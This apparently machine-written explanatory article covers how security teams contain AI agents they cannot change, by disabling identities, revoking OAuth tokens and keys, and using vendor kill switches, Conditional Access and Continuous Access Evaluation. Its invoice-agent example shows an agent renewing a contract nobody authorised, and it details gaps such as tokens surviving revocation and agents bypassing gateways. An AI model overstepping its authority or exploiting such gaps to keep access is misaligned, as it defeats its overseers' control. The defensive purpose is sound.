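# Containing AI agents by revoking their identities and credentials when the customer cannot change the runtime

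## What a customer can and cannot stop

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out through other software. It might read mail, change records or pay bills. Many of the agents at work in an organisation run on software that the organisation cannot change, because a vendor operates the agent in its own cloud, an employee has signed up for one privately, or a colleague has built one on a no-code platform. When such an agent misreads its task, or an attacker plants instructions in something it reads, the security team often cannot halt the program. The team can still disable the identities and credentials, such as accounts and keys, that the agent uses to reach company systems. Limiting an agent this way, without touching the software that runs it, is called identity-level containment.

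An agent can cause trouble even when no attacker is involved. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security officers, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices aren't delayed. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, so every technical check passes. But renewal means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. An employee would have asked someone, and a conventional program would have stopped because its rules did not cover the case.

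### One request, from the model to the company's systems

Suppose that a software vendor runs this invoice agent in its own cloud on behalf of a manufacturer, and follow the renewal payment through.

The runtime is the software and machines on which the agent runs, including the loop that calls the model and its tools. It combines the agent's instructions, the notice about the subscription and a description of the available tools into a text, and sends this to a language model, which the vendor may well rent from another firm. The model returns more text, including a request in a fixed format to call the payment tool with a certain supplier and amount. The model has no connection of its own to the manufacturer's accounting system, so the runtime reads the request, fetches a credential for the accounting system and sends the call. The accounting system checks the credential, makes the payment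 and returns a confirmation. The runtime adds the confirmation to the text and calls the model again, repeating the process until the task ends or something breaks the loop.

Three parties control this path. The model provider controls the model, and the vendor controls the runtime and any credentials it has stored there. The manufacturer controls the settings of its accounting system, even if another company hosts that system, and normally controls the service that issues the credentials. Under OpenAI's similar division of responsibility, a platform that stores credentials must protect them, while the enterprise is responsible for which data and applications the agent may reach and how much authority it receives. If the vendor's agent must pass through a gateway on the manufacturer's own network, the manufacturer controls that gateway even though the request began elsewhere.

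### Credentials and whose they are

Companies usually rely on an identity provider instead of keeping a separate list of users in every application. An identity provider is a service, such as Microsoft Entra or Okta, that authenticates people and software and issues tokens to them. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that an agent presents to a service with each request. A refresh token lasts longer, and the runtime exchanges it for new access tokens when the old ones expire, so an agent can keep working for weeks after a single sign-in.

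Tokens are issued under a grant, which is the recorded permission a user or administrator gives an application to act on an account. Clicking "Allow" when an app asks to read your calendar creates a grant. Grants and both kinds of token are part of OAuth, the standard that lets one application get limited access to an account on another without learning the password.

An API key is a fixed secret that a service issues, and it often works until somebody deletes or replaces it. The service typically checks the key without contacting the identity provider, so disabling a user's account in the company directory may not disable keys the user created.

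Agent platforms keep these credentials in connectors. A connector is a stored link to another service and holds the refresh token, key or password for it. The user sees a tile marked "Mail" or "Accounting" and has no particular reason to think about the credential behind it.

The effect of disabling an account also depends on whose identity the agent uses. Under delegated access, the agent acts with a person's identity and permissions. The accounting system may then record that a finance clerk made the agent's payment, and disabling the clerk's account to stop the agent also stops the clerk. An agent can instead have its own identity, a directory entry that belongs to no person, which the company can disable without interrupting the clerk's work. OpenAI recommends keeping agents distinct from workforce identities so that a company can observe what they do and enforce limits on them.

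### Vendor-hosted, personal-account and no-code agents

A vendor-hosted agent runs in the cloud of the company that sells it. A typical example is a customer-support assistant that reads incoming tickets, looks up orders and issues small refunds. The customer gets an administration page with the settings the vendor chose to include. The customer cannot log in to the machines, end a process, or insert its own check between the model's request and the tool call. OpenAI warns that the customer may also be unable to see some of the infrastructure behind the agent.

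When an agent runs on an employee's personal account, the employer doesn't even have an administration page. For example, a salesperson might pay for an AI assistant with a private card, sign up with a private address, and link it to the work mailbox so that it can sort mail and propose meeting times. The contract is between the salesperson and the provider. The security team cannot open or close the account or read the agent's history, and the first trace it finds may be the access grant that the mail service recorded when the salesperson approved the link.

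No-code agents are made in visual editors. Someone in finance might draw a flow in which the agent picks up each invoice from a shared mailbox, copies the figures into a spreadsheet and posts a note to the team's chat. The platform's operator runs the agent's loop. If the employer holds the subscription, its administrator may be able to switch the whole agent off, but cannot change how the platform executes it, and can block a single tool only where the platform offers such a setting. If the person who made the agent signed in to its mailbox, spreadsheet and chat connectors with a personal work account, the agent has that person's permissions, possibly even when a colleague starts it.

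The categories overlap, since a no-code platform is itself a vendor's cloud and an employee can build a no-code agent from a private account. They are still worth distinguishing because the employer has much more administrative control in some cases than in others.

Customers do have some control over the runtime when an agent runs on a company laptop. SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026 that Falcon Guardian, from the security company CrowdStrike, lets administrators list the agents permitted on a managed device and blocks all others.

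### What a kill switch needs

A tool-level kill switch is a control in or next to the runtime that blocks an agent's tool calls or halts its session. All of the agent's traffic must pass through it, and it must be able to distinguish that agent from others. Someone must also have the authority to trip it and a reason to do so in time. A company that runs its own agents can route every call through a tool gateway, a checkpoint between agents and tools that allows or blocks each call. It can then block payments while still allowing searches. A customer of someone else's runtime can do this only if the vendor agrees to route calls through such a gateway.

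Two commercial products with "kill switch" in their names show how hard these conditions are to meet, though both control the agent's access to models and so affect its use of tools only indirectly.

The first comes from MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems. Its *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes two policies for Omni Gateway. Both are available only on gateways that the customer manages itself, and both attach to model proxies, the gateway addresses through which agents send requests to a model. Rogue Agent Detection monitors the traffic for leaks of personal data, privilege escalation, prompt injection (hostile instructions in the material an agent reads) and anything else the customer describes in a rule. Agent Kill Switch refuses requests from an agent that an administrator has quarantined.

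Setting this up takes considerable work. The customer registers each agent under a unique name and ID, links it to its model proxies, and sets it up as a service identity in the identity provider. The identity provider must then include the identifiers of the agent and the person it acts for in the tokens it issues, which are JSON Web Tokens, signed pieces of text made up of named fields called claims. A third policy validates the token, and the kill switch compares one of the claims, character for character, with its list of blocked agents. The two main policies, the detector and the kill switch, must use the same claim, or the switch could block a different identity from the one the detector flagged. The customer must repeat the set-up on every model proxy, because a quarantined agent can still use any proxy that lacks the kill-switch policy.

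A flagged agent stays listed on a review page until an administrator quarantines it or clears the flags, and an administrator can later undo the quarantine. Requiring a human decision protects useful agents from false alarms, but a harmful agent keeps its access until someone reviews it.

MuleSoft describes quarantine as stopping the agent from acting, which seems roughly right for an agent that needs the model to pick every next step. However, the policy does not block individual tool calls or invalidate the tokens the agent already holds for the accounting system or the mailbox. An agent in a vendor's cloud also normally reaches its model by the vendor's own route, so none of that traffic passes through the customer's gateway. The policy identifies agents by tokens from the customer's identity provider, so if an agent is set up as MuleSoft requires, the customer could also disable its identity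 there directly.

CrowdStrike released its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, and accounts of what it does conflict. *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the live feature blocks an agent's access to its models through an AI gateway, either CrowdStrike's own or a third party's. Termination on the device was to follow "soon", with no date, and controls over identities, cloud environments, business applications and browsers were still in development. *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026) also says the switch works through connected gateways, and that it does not delete the agent's code. But CrowdStrike's autumn release page (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes a switch that uses the company's monitoring software on the device, called a sensor, to terminate agents and prevent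 them from running again. The page also includes a warning that it may discuss unreleased features, so customers probably had the gateway control in November and were waiting for the rest.

CrowdStrike's kill switch also leaves the decision to a human. The company's product chief, AJ Shipley, told reporters that an operator can cut off one agent or, if necessary, all AI at once (Alspach, *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*, 2026). The Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik compared the switch to an emergency brake that cannot undo what has already happened, and said its value would depend on how fast the customer detects abnormal behaviour and which environments the product covers (Slashdot, *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?*, 2026). Coverage is the main difficulty with agents that the customer does not run. The sensor needs a device that the customer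 manages, and the gateway needs traffic routed through it. A support assistant in a vendor's cloud ordinarily provides neither.

### Where someone can interrupt a request

| Control point | What acting there stops | Who can operate it |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Further output from the model, and so the agent's next decisions | Whoever runs the gateway to the model or holds the model account; for a vendor-hosted agent, normally the vendor |
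| Runtime | The loop itself, including tool calls it has not yet sent | The vendor or platform operator; the customer only on machines it manages, or through an off switch that the operator provides |
| Tool gateway | Particular tool calls, while others continue | The customer, if it runs the gateway and the agent's calls pass through it |
| Identity | New tokens for the agent and, once services enforce the change, use of the old ones | The customer's identity administrators, for accounts and applications in its own directory |
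| Receiving service | Any request the service refuses, whatever state the agent is in | The service's administrators; for the company's own mail, files and records, the customer |

For the support assistant, the salesperson's helper and the finance team's invoice flow, the first three rows mostly belong to somebody else, but the bottom two remain with the customer. Identity-level containment is possible because the customer still decides which credentials its own systems accept. The vendor's loop may keep running and the model may keep requesting the mailbox, but a mail service that rejects the token will not return the mail. This fits OpenAI's general advice to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit.

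The customer can cut off access only to its own systems. If the invoice agent also holds a key to a supplier's ordering site, the supplier decides whether that key works. Revoking an identity is also less precise than using a tool gateway. Revoking the invoice agent's access to the accounting system would prevent the unwanted renewal but also hold up every legitimate invoice, which is why OpenAI advises responders to revoke the narrowest authority affected.

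OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations, because ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and revoking a credential does not halt work already under way. Responders should be able to do both. A customer that cannot change the runtime can directly revoke credentials, but to stop the agent it has to go to the vendor, the platform operator or the employee who owns the account.

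## Finding and disabling the identity an agent uses

Before a team can revoke a credential, it has to find out which one the agent used. Suppose the manufacturer's accounting system shows an unexpected payment to a document-signing company. The record gives the time, the amount and the account that made the payment. That account might be the invoice agent's own, that of the finance clerk who set the agent up, or a general integration account that several other programs share. Disabling the wrong account could interrupt payroll and still leave the agent able to make more payments.

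*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that ownership is often unclear because the agent that chooses an action, the person who requested the task, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate. An investigator therefore needs to know which credential the agent presented, whose authority it carried, and through which chain of delegation the agent received it.

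### From the action back to the credential

The best place to start is usually the log of the service that received the harmful request. It should show which user account, application or key was behind the request. If it is an account in the company's directory, the identity provider's sign-in log should show when the provider issued a token for that service, and to whom. The sign-in may come some time before the harmful request, because one token can serve many requests. If no sign-in matches, the agent probably used a credential that the identity provider did not issue, such as an API key.

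Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* lists which Microsoft Entra log records each kind of request. When an agent acts under its own identity, the entry is in the service principal sign-in log (a service principal represents an application in a company's directory). When an agent acts through a user account made for it, the entry is among the non-interactive user sign-ins, which happen without a person at the keyboard. The agentType field marks both kinds of entry as an agent's activity. When a person signs in to an agent, the entry is in the ordinary user sign-in log.

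Anyone with the Reports Reader role can narrow these logs with two filters, according to Microsoft's guide to managing agent identities. "Is Agent" takes yes or no. "Agent type" separates agent identities from agents' user accounts and from blueprints, the templates Entra uses to create agent identities. A team can also script the same search through Microsoft Graph, the company's programming interface.

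Entra's audit log, which covers changes to the directory, is harder to search because it files events about agents under the older object types on which Microsoft built them. Creating an agent identity appears as "add service principal", and creating a blueprint appears as "add application". Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* tells administrators to check agentType both in the part of the event that names who made the change and in the part that names what changed. Any value other than "notAgentic" means an agent was involved. Both parts matter in an incident because an agent with enough permissions could have created or altered other identities before anyone noticed it.

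Okta's System Log used to record the registration and deactivation of AI agents under the same event types as other automated software. Okta (2026) introduced separate event types for AI agents in a preview release on 2 December 2026. Companies may need to rewrite alerts that rely on the shared event types.

An agent identity's entry in Entra lists its permissions, the owners who look after it technically, and the sponsors who are accountable for its purpose. If a sponsor leaves the company, Entra transfers the role to that person's manager, so someone should be able to tell the security team whether renewing a contract was part of the agent's job.

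### Five kinds of identity

An agent may use its own identity, a person's identity, a user account made for it, a service account it shares with other programs, or an API key. The table shows how to disable each one.

| Identity the agent uses | What to disable | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity | The agent's entry in the directory | No other account, though people who depend on the agent's work lose that |
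| A person's, through delegated access | The agent's permission to act for that person, or the person's ability to sign in to the agent | That person loses the agent; disabling the whole account would also take away the person's mail, files and applications |
| A user account made for the agent | That account, and the agent identity linked to it | Colleagues who rely on its mailbox, chats or calendar |
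| A shared service account | The agent's own secret for the account if it has one, otherwise the account | With the whole account disabled, every program that signs in with it |
| An API key | The key, at the service that issued it | Every program that holds a copy of the key |

An agent with its own identity is the easiest to contain. Microsoft's example is an agent that produces a daily report and sends it to a group of employees, with no user present. Disabling its identity stops the report and nothing else. But Okta, which sells identities for agents, says only 22% of organisations have identities tied to their agents.

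One agent can also use more than one identity. For example, an assistant that reads mail on a user's behalf might authenticate as itself to send a text message through a service that users can't access. A responder who stops looking after finding one sign-in may miss the other identity.

With delegated access, what to disable depends on what went wrong. If a clerk gave an agent a foolish instruction, or approved an agent the company doesn't trust, withdrawing that clerk's permission may be enough. If an attacker has taken over the agent, it may hold delegated access from every employee who uses it, and disabling one clerk's account would leave the others exposed. The team then has to disable the application through which the agent gets its tokens, which stops everyone from using the agent. Disabling a person's whole account makes sense mainly when the attacker may also have the person's password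 or devices.

Some agents have a mailbox, a calendar and a place in the team's chat, as an employee would. For these, an Entra administrator creates a user account and links it to the agent's identity. The account can hold software licences and belong to security groups. When it is disabled, someone has to take over any work that colleagues have waiting in its mailbox. If a company gave an agent an ordinary employee account instead of Entra's special type for agents, the sign-in log will probably show nothing to distinguish the agent from a person.

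Disabling a shared service account causes the widest interruptions. A company might have created one account to move data between its ordering and accounting systems, then reused it for a stock update, a payroll export and the invoice agent. The log shows the account but may not show which program used it, in which case the investigator has to compare times and network addresses. If each program has its own secret for the account, the team can delete the agent's secret and leave the others. If they all share one password, the team can either disable the account, which stops every program, or give every program except the agent a new password, which leaves the agent with access until the change is finished.

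API keys present the same choice, and vendor-hosted agents often depend on them. Okta (2026), announcing a gateway for agents in July, said that some third-party agents' code is hard to adapt to a customer's identity system, so IT teams connect them with static credentials. The agents then have broad access, and nobody can tell which user was behind a request. Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise* says that revoking access in such a set-up means rotating keys across all downstream applications. Okta sells the alternative and has reason to stress the inconvenience, but the problem is real if several applications use the same key. Outside an incident, the team would create a new key, move the legitimate programs to it and then delete the old one. During an incident, it may have to delete the old key first and repair the other programs afterwards.

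### Disabling an agent in Microsoft Entra

An agent identity in Entra is a type of service principal for AI agents. Recent versions of Microsoft's agent-building products, including Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, create one for each agent. Other software vendors can also supply blueprints for agent identities, and a user or administrator at the customer adds a blueprint to the company's directory by consenting to it.

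To disable an agent, an administrator with at least the Agent ID Administrator role opens the list of agent identities in the Entra admin center, selects the agent and chooses "Disable". The administrator can also select several agents and disable them together. An agent's owners and sponsors can disable it themselves from the My Account portal, so a finance manager who sponsors the invoice agent doesn't have to wait for the security team. Once an agent is disabled, Entra stops issuing it new tokens, but tokens it already holds may keep working for a time.

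According to Microsoft, disabling a blueprint blocks the existing agent identities under it and prevents the creation of new ones. This is useful when the fault is in the shared design, for example if every agent built from the blueprint has excessive permissions. It may also be safer when credentials have been stolen. Agents use credentials that Entra manages through the blueprint, so a thief could presumably impersonate other agents made from it. However, disabling the blueprint stops every agent under it, including those that were working properly.

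Entra also offers "Confirm compromise", which sets an agent's risk level to high. This blocks the agent only if the company already has a policy that refuses high-risk agents, whereas "Disable" works without one.

### The three policies that block tokens

Conditional Access is Entra's system of if-then rules for access. Entra checks these rules at each request for an access token and issues the token only if they allow it. A rule might require a person to give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, but an agent cannot supply one. *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra* (Farooque, 2026), a post by a Microsoft employee, lists blocking as the only control available for an agent's own sign-ins.

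Microsoft provides instructions for three blocking policies, each of which applies across the whole company:

- "Block agent identity authentication" covers all agent identities and all resources. It stops agents from getting tokens as themselves.
- "Block agent's user account authentication" covers all agents acting as users, again for all resources. It stops agents that have a user account of their own.
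- "Block users signing into agents" covers all human users, but only when they request tokens for agents. It stops people from opening agents and stops agents from acting on their behalf, while agents that run by themselves continue.

Together, the three policies let an administrator temporarily block all the agents that Entra recognises without changing any agent's entry. They require a Premium P1 licence and the Conditional Access Administrator role, which is not the role that disables individual agents. Microsoft recommends starting each policy in report-only mode, in which Entra records what the policy would have blocked but lets it through. Its step-by-step instructions leave the policies in that mode, so a team that follows them in an emergency will block nothing until it switches the policies on.

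An administrator can also limit a policy to a single blueprint or to agents with a given label. For example, a policy can block every agent labeled "Confidential" because it handles sensitive data, including agents that receive the label later.

A company can use the same system to block agents automatically. Microsoft's ID Protection service checks for six kinds of unusual behaviour by agents, including sudden spikes in sign-ins and access to unfamiliar resources, and assigns each agent a risk level. A Conditional Access policy can then refuse tokens to high-risk agents. Microsoft calls these detections "offline" because the service calculates them after the sign-in, so the agent may already have done something harmful. The service requires the more expensive P2 licence while it is in preview.

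### Why a policy aimed at the agent misses delegated access

Agents that work through delegated access can keep their access even after an administrator blocks all agent identities, because Conditional Access chooses which policies to apply based on the access token's subject. Each token has exactly one subject, the identity to which Entra issued it, and one audience, the service meant to accept it.

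Suppose that the finance clerk asks an agent to find last month's invoices in the clerk's mailbox. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The clerk signs in to the agent's application. Entra issues a token with the clerk as subject and the application as audience.
2. The model requests a search of the mailbox. The mail service would reject the clerk's first token, whose audience is the agent's application.
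3. The software behind the agent sends that token to Entra and asks for another one for the mail service. Entra checks its policies again and issues a token with the mail service as audience. The subject is still the clerk.
4. The mail service receives the new token and returns whatever the clerk is entitled to read.

The agent is not the subject of either token, so a policy assigned to agent identities doesn't apply. Microsoft tells administrators to assign policies for this kind of access to users or groups instead.

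If the administrator blocks the clerk from the mail service to stop the agent, the clerk will presumably lose ordinary access to mail too, because the subject and audience are the same whether the request comes from an agent or a mail program. The policy that blocks users from signing in to agents avoids this by acting at step 1. Without a token for the agent's application, the software has nothing to exchange for a mailbox token, but the clerk can still open the mailbox directly. An administrator can limit the policy to certain users or agents.

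Rules about location don't help much either. In delegated access, Conditional Access checks the network the user signs in from, not where the agent runs. So blocking the IP addresses of a vendor's data centre would not stop the vendor's agent from acting for a clerk who signed in at the office.

Microsoft recommends the policies to administrators who want to stop delegated agents "without disabling the agent identity objects themselves", which implies that disabling the objects would stop the agents too. But the result probably depends on how the agent is built. The exchange in step 3 may take place in the agent's application, the platform that hosts it, a separate piece of connecting software or the tool that the agent calls. If the component that requests the token has its own registration in Entra, disabling the agent's identity might not affect that component. After disabling the identity,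 a responder should check the sign-in log for new tokens.

### Agents the policies do not cover

Conditional Access protects only services that rely on Entra for their tokens, so it cannot block an agent that presents an API key. If the invoice agent reads mail with an Entra token but pays bills with an API key from the accounting system, it could still pay them with all three policies in force.

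Older agents are another gap because earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry may have registered them as ordinary applications. Some carry a tag that identifies them as AI agents, but they have no agent identity, and Entra treats them like any other application. A policy for "all agent identities" therefore probably doesn't affect them, and the log filters for agents probably miss them too. To contain one, the administrator has to find it in the general list of applications and disable it there. A company that has used these products for some years would benefit from listing its older agents before it has to contain one.

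The policies also treat an agent's identity and its user account separately. A policy that blocks a blueprint covers the agent identities made from it but not the user accounts linked to them. Administrators cannot select particular agents' user accounts by group or label, because the only available scope is all agents acting as users. For stopping just one such agent, disabling its user account and identity directly is more practical than writing a policy.

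Microsoft warns companies to weigh the effects before banning agent identities altogether. Existing agents may fail, sometimes without a clear error, and some of Microsoft's own products may fall back on ordinary application identities. Employees who still want an agent may build it on a generic application identity, which makes it harder to tell from other software. The company would then have about as many agents as before but fewer ways to find them. Microsoft doesn't say how often this happens, but a team under pressure to automate its invoices has an incentive to use whatever identity still works.

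Banning new agents from outside vendors also stops users from consenting to those vendors' other applications, because Entra has no setting that blocks consent for agents alone. Microsoft suggests that companies that find this too restrictive leave consent on and use the blocking policies to deny tokens to unapproved agents.

### Okta's kill switch

Okta's product for managing agents, Okta for AI Agents, has a feature the company calls a kill switch. In June 2026, Okta's support site described it as a manual procedure for disabling the agent's record, then the application linked to it, then the associated authorization server.

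Okta's developer reference page *AI agents* describes how each component helps give the agent access. The agent's record is its directory entry, and the agent proves its identity with a cryptographic key registered there. People sign in to the agent through the linked application so that the agent can act for them. The authorization server issues the access tokens that a protected service accepts. Disabling all three stops the agent from getting new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them.

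Disabling the authorization server will also cut off any other programs that get their tokens from it. A company that expects to use the kill switch could give its riskier agents a separate authorization server, though this means more administration.

Okta's marketing makes the switch sound faster and more complete than this. When Okta announced its plans for agents, it wrote that it could instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens if the agent strayed from its task. The product's datasheet is closer to the support article and describes manual deactivation that prevents new token requests. The support article also states that policy violations and unusual behaviour do not trigger the switch. It advises customers who need a near-real-time response to set up alerts in their security monitoring system and keep written instructions for the person who answers them. Automatic triggers were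 on Okta's roadmap.

They appear not to have shipped by early December 2026. In September, Okta (2026) announced that technology from Permiso Security, which it had recently acquired, would later help customers detect and respond to threats from AI identities. Later that month, Okta's president of products and technology, Ric Smith, said in a broadcast interview that the company's new gateway could observe a model's proposed actions and make decisions about them, as Anthony reported in *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* (2026). Okta plans to add authorization based on an agent's intent in 2027. How to keep such permissions narrow without blocking legitimate work remains an open research question.

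The preview release of 2 December made the manual switch faster. Its "Runtime Kill Switch" works for agents linked to Okta's Agent Gateway, a tool gateway that also keeps the credentials for company systems out of the agent's reach. When an administrator deactivates an agent, the gateway starts rejecting its requests, usually within seconds, even if the agent's token hasn't expired. Other agents are unaffected, and nobody has to replace any keys. However, a person or program still has to deactivate the agent.

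The customer could write that program itself. Okta has an API for deactivating agents, so the customer could set an alert to call it, creating the automatic trigger that Okta has not yet supplied.

The gateway can cover some vendor-hosted agents. Okta says it works with any agent that can connect to an external server using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools, and gives Salesforce's Agentforce as an example. The customer doesn't have to change the agent's code, but the agent's connections must lead to the gateway. If the vendor's platform also stores a direct connection to the customer's mail service, the agent can use it to bypass the gateway.

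### Suspending an identity or deleting it

Disabling an identity suspends it. In Entra, the directory keeps the agent's entry, its metadata and the names of the people responsible for it. Okta says that deactivating an agent leaves its owners, credentials and sign-on settings unchanged. An investigator can still see what the agent had permission to do, and an administrator who has disabled the wrong agent can reverse the mistake quickly.

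Re-enabling an agent in Entra restores its access, and may also restore access for an attacker who has copied its credentials. Microsoft advises administrators to replace a compromised agent's credentials before re-enabling it, or to retire its identity. After a false alarm, they need only dismiss the risk and re-enable the agent. In Okta, an agent that uses the gateway must authenticate again after reactivation, but deactivation does not replace the key it uses to authenticate.

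Okta's *Update AI agents* specifies that an agent must always have at least one active credential, so an administrator cannot contain an agent by removing its only key. Instead, the administrator has to deactivate the agent, add a new key, and then deactivate and delete the old one.

Okta lets administrators delete an agent only if it is already inactive, so they cannot delete a working agent in one hasty step. Deletion removes the agent's record, and software that requests it then gets a "not found" error. Identity providers normally store their logs apart from the directory, so deleting an agent should not erase the entries for its past sign-ins and actions. However, those entries may then refer to an identifier that no longer matches any record. An investigator who wants to know who owned the agent, what it could reach or which key it used will have to piece this together from older log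 entries, if the company has kept them.

Teams should therefore suspend an agent during an incident and delete it only after the investigation, once they have saved a copy of its permissions, owners and credentials. Okta does not let administrators delete agents imported from another platform. When they delete an agent they registered by hand, it disappears from Okta but remains in the application that runs it.

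## Ending access that was already granted

An invoice agent may keep paying bills with the access token it already holds for an hour or more after an administrator disables it in the company's directory. How long this lasts depends mostly on how the accounting system checks tokens.

### Why an old token still works

Many access tokens are self-contained, which means that everything a service needs for its decision is inside the token. The JSON Web Tokens that Microsoft Entra issues are of this type. A service that receives one checks it roughly as follows:

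1. The service has already downloaded Entra's public keys, and it uses an identifier in the token to pick the right one.
2. With that key it verifies the token's signature. A valid signature shows that Entra issued the token and that nobody has altered it since.
3. It checks that the token names the right issuer, and names this service as the audience.
4. It checks the expiry time, reads the permissions and decides whether to allow the request.

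The service never checks the agent's status with Entra. Microsoft suggests that services look for new public keys about once a day, and this may be their only contact with Entra. If an administrator disabled the agent ten minutes ago, the token's signature is still valid and its expiry time hasn't changed.

A token can instead be a handle, a string that means nothing by itself and points to a record at the issuer. The service has to ask the issuer what the handle permits each time the agent presents it, so once an administrator cancels the record, the agent loses access at its next request. However, this adds a network request to every call, and the service can't approve anything when the issuer is unreachable.

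Entra gives each self-contained token a random lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes by default, averaging 75 minutes. For companies that don't use Conditional Access, the default is two hours for clients such as Teams. Some of Microsoft's other pages still give the lifetime as one hour. On Okta's built-in authorization server, the lifetime is 60 minutes and customers cannot change it.

*Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the German security company ERNW, applies these figures to an incident. After an administrator disables a user's account and revokes all its refresh tokens, an attacker's access token may keep working for up to 90 minutes.

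### Revoking a token under the OAuth standard

The standard method for cancelling an OAuth token is RFC 7009, which Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu published as *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (2013). It works like this:

1. The client, meaning the application that holds the token, sends the token to a revocation address at the authorization server, along with its own credentials.
2. The server verifies the credentials and checks that it issued the token to this client. If it didn't, it refuses the request.
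3. The server invalidates the token. Depending on its policy, it may also invalidate related tokens and the grant behind them.
4. The server replies with status code 200, for success. If it replies with 503 instead, the client must assume that the token still exists, and can try again later.

The server also returns 200 if the token was already invalid, because the submitted token is unusable either way. So a responder who enters a mistyped token will see a success code while the real token still works.

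Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote the standard for routine cleanup, such as when a user logs out or uninstalls an application, and they state that it isn't intended as a countermeasure to token theft. It is poorly suited to an agent in someone else's cloud, because the client is the vendor's runtime and the security team normally has neither the token nor the vendor's credentials. The team can ask the vendor to send the revocation request. Otherwise it has to use the administration pages of the identity provider or the receiving service, where it may be able to cancel tokens and grants without the client's help.

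The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. When a client revokes a refresh token, a server that supports both should also invalidate every access token under the same grant. When a client revokes an access token, the server may also revoke the refresh token.

If a responder revokes only the access token, the runtime can use its refresh token to get a new access token, probably within seconds, and the agent continues. If the responder revokes only the refresh token, the agent can't renew its access but may keep using the current access token until it expires. If both tokens are revoked but the grant remains, the finance clerk's permission is still on record. The next time the clerk opens the agent, the identity provider may issue new tokens without asking for consent again.

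An agent with its own identity typically has no refresh token. When its access token expires, its software authenticates again with the agent's own key, so revoking tokens without disabling the identity only makes the agent sign in sooner. The safer order is to stop the agent from renewing its access, by disabling the identity or removing the grant, and then revoke the access tokens.

Even a complete revocation can fail to reach the service. ERNW points out that a revocation request informs only the authorization server. A service that checks self-contained tokens itself never contacts that server, so it keeps accepting tokens the server has revoked.

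### Asking the issuer about each token

A service can close this gap by asking the authorization server whether a token is still valid. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662, Richer, 2015) defines how. When the invoice agent presents its token, the accounting system sends it to the authorization server along with the accounting system's own credentials, which are required so that strangers can't use the server to test guessed tokens. The server checks whether the token has expired or been revoked, whether its signature is valid and whether this service may accept it.

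The reply contains a field called "active". If this field is true, the reply can also list the token's permissions, its expiry time and the user who authorised it. If it is false, the server should add nothing more, not even why the token is inactive. The method works for both handles and self-contained tokens.

A revocation then takes effect at the agent's next request, unless the service has stored an earlier reply. Richer allows services to store replies to reduce traffic, but warns that a revoked token can still work in the meantime. If the accounting system keeps replies for five minutes, the agent may have access for up to five more minutes. Services with sensitive data can stop storing replies and accept the extra load.

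The load is greater with agents than with people, because agents make many small calls. If each check took 50 milliseconds, a task of 400 calls would take 20 seconds longer. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a proposal for agents that pass authority to one another, describes this kind of delay as acceptable in most cases. It also considers tokens that last only about five minutes. These limit the damage without a check at every use, but the agent has to stop regularly to renew them.

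Entra supports neither standard. An authorization server that supports them must list the relevant addresses in a public configuration file, and ERNW found neither address in Entra's. Microsoft says it left out introspection because an extra round trip for every call would be too much at its scale. Another draft proposed a list of revoked tokens that services could download at intervals, but it expired without becoming a standard.

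### Continuous Access Evaluation

Microsoft first tried shortening token lifetimes and found that this made its services less reliable "without eliminating risks". It then built Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), in which Entra notifies participating services when something important happens to an account. Suppose that the clerk's agent is reading mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, and an administrator revokes the clerk's sessions. Microsoft describes the sequence that follows:

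1. Entra sends Exchange a revocation event for the clerk.
2. The agent's software presents its access token, which hasn't expired.
3. Exchange finds the event and rejects the token with a 401 error and a "claim challenge", a signal to the software to get a new token instead of reusing the stored one.
4. The software sends its refresh token and the challenge to Entra. Entra evaluates all the conditions again and requires the clerk to sign in.

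The agent can't complete that sign-in by itself, so it loses access until the clerk returns. The clerk keeps the account and only has to sign in again, though presumably on every device.

Entra sends such an event when an administrator disables or deletes a user's account or revokes all its refresh tokens, when someone changes the account's password or turns on multifactor authentication for it, and when Microsoft's ID Protection service rates the user as high risk. A change of policy or group membership doesn't trigger an event and can take up to a day to reach the services, although Microsoft has cut the delay to two hours in some cases. So a team that removes an agent's user account from a security group, or blocks it with a Conditional Access policy, should also revoke the account's sessions.

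Microsoft aims for enforcement in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. ERNW timed it on four services, triggering each documented event three times and sending a request every 10 seconds until the service refused. SharePoint Online and Teams usually cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange Online often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset. Microsoft Graph, through which programs can also reach mail and files, took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes to respond to the same event. Three measurements per case are too few for precise figures, but every service cut off access long before an ordinary token would have expired.

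Rules about network location took effect immediately in every test, because the service can compare each request's address with a list it already has. But a responder who writes a new location rule during an incident would still have to wait for it to reach the service.

The larger problem is that few services support CAE. ERNW was able to inspect tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own services, and only 33 of those services, or about 4.5%, supported it. ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys, in Azure Storage, or in Azure Resource Manager, which controls a company's cloud resources. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that Microsoft added support for Azure DevOps in 2025 and for Power Platform, the product family that includes Copilot Studio, in August 2026. Other companies' services cannot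 take part in CAE directly because Microsoft has no public interface for it.

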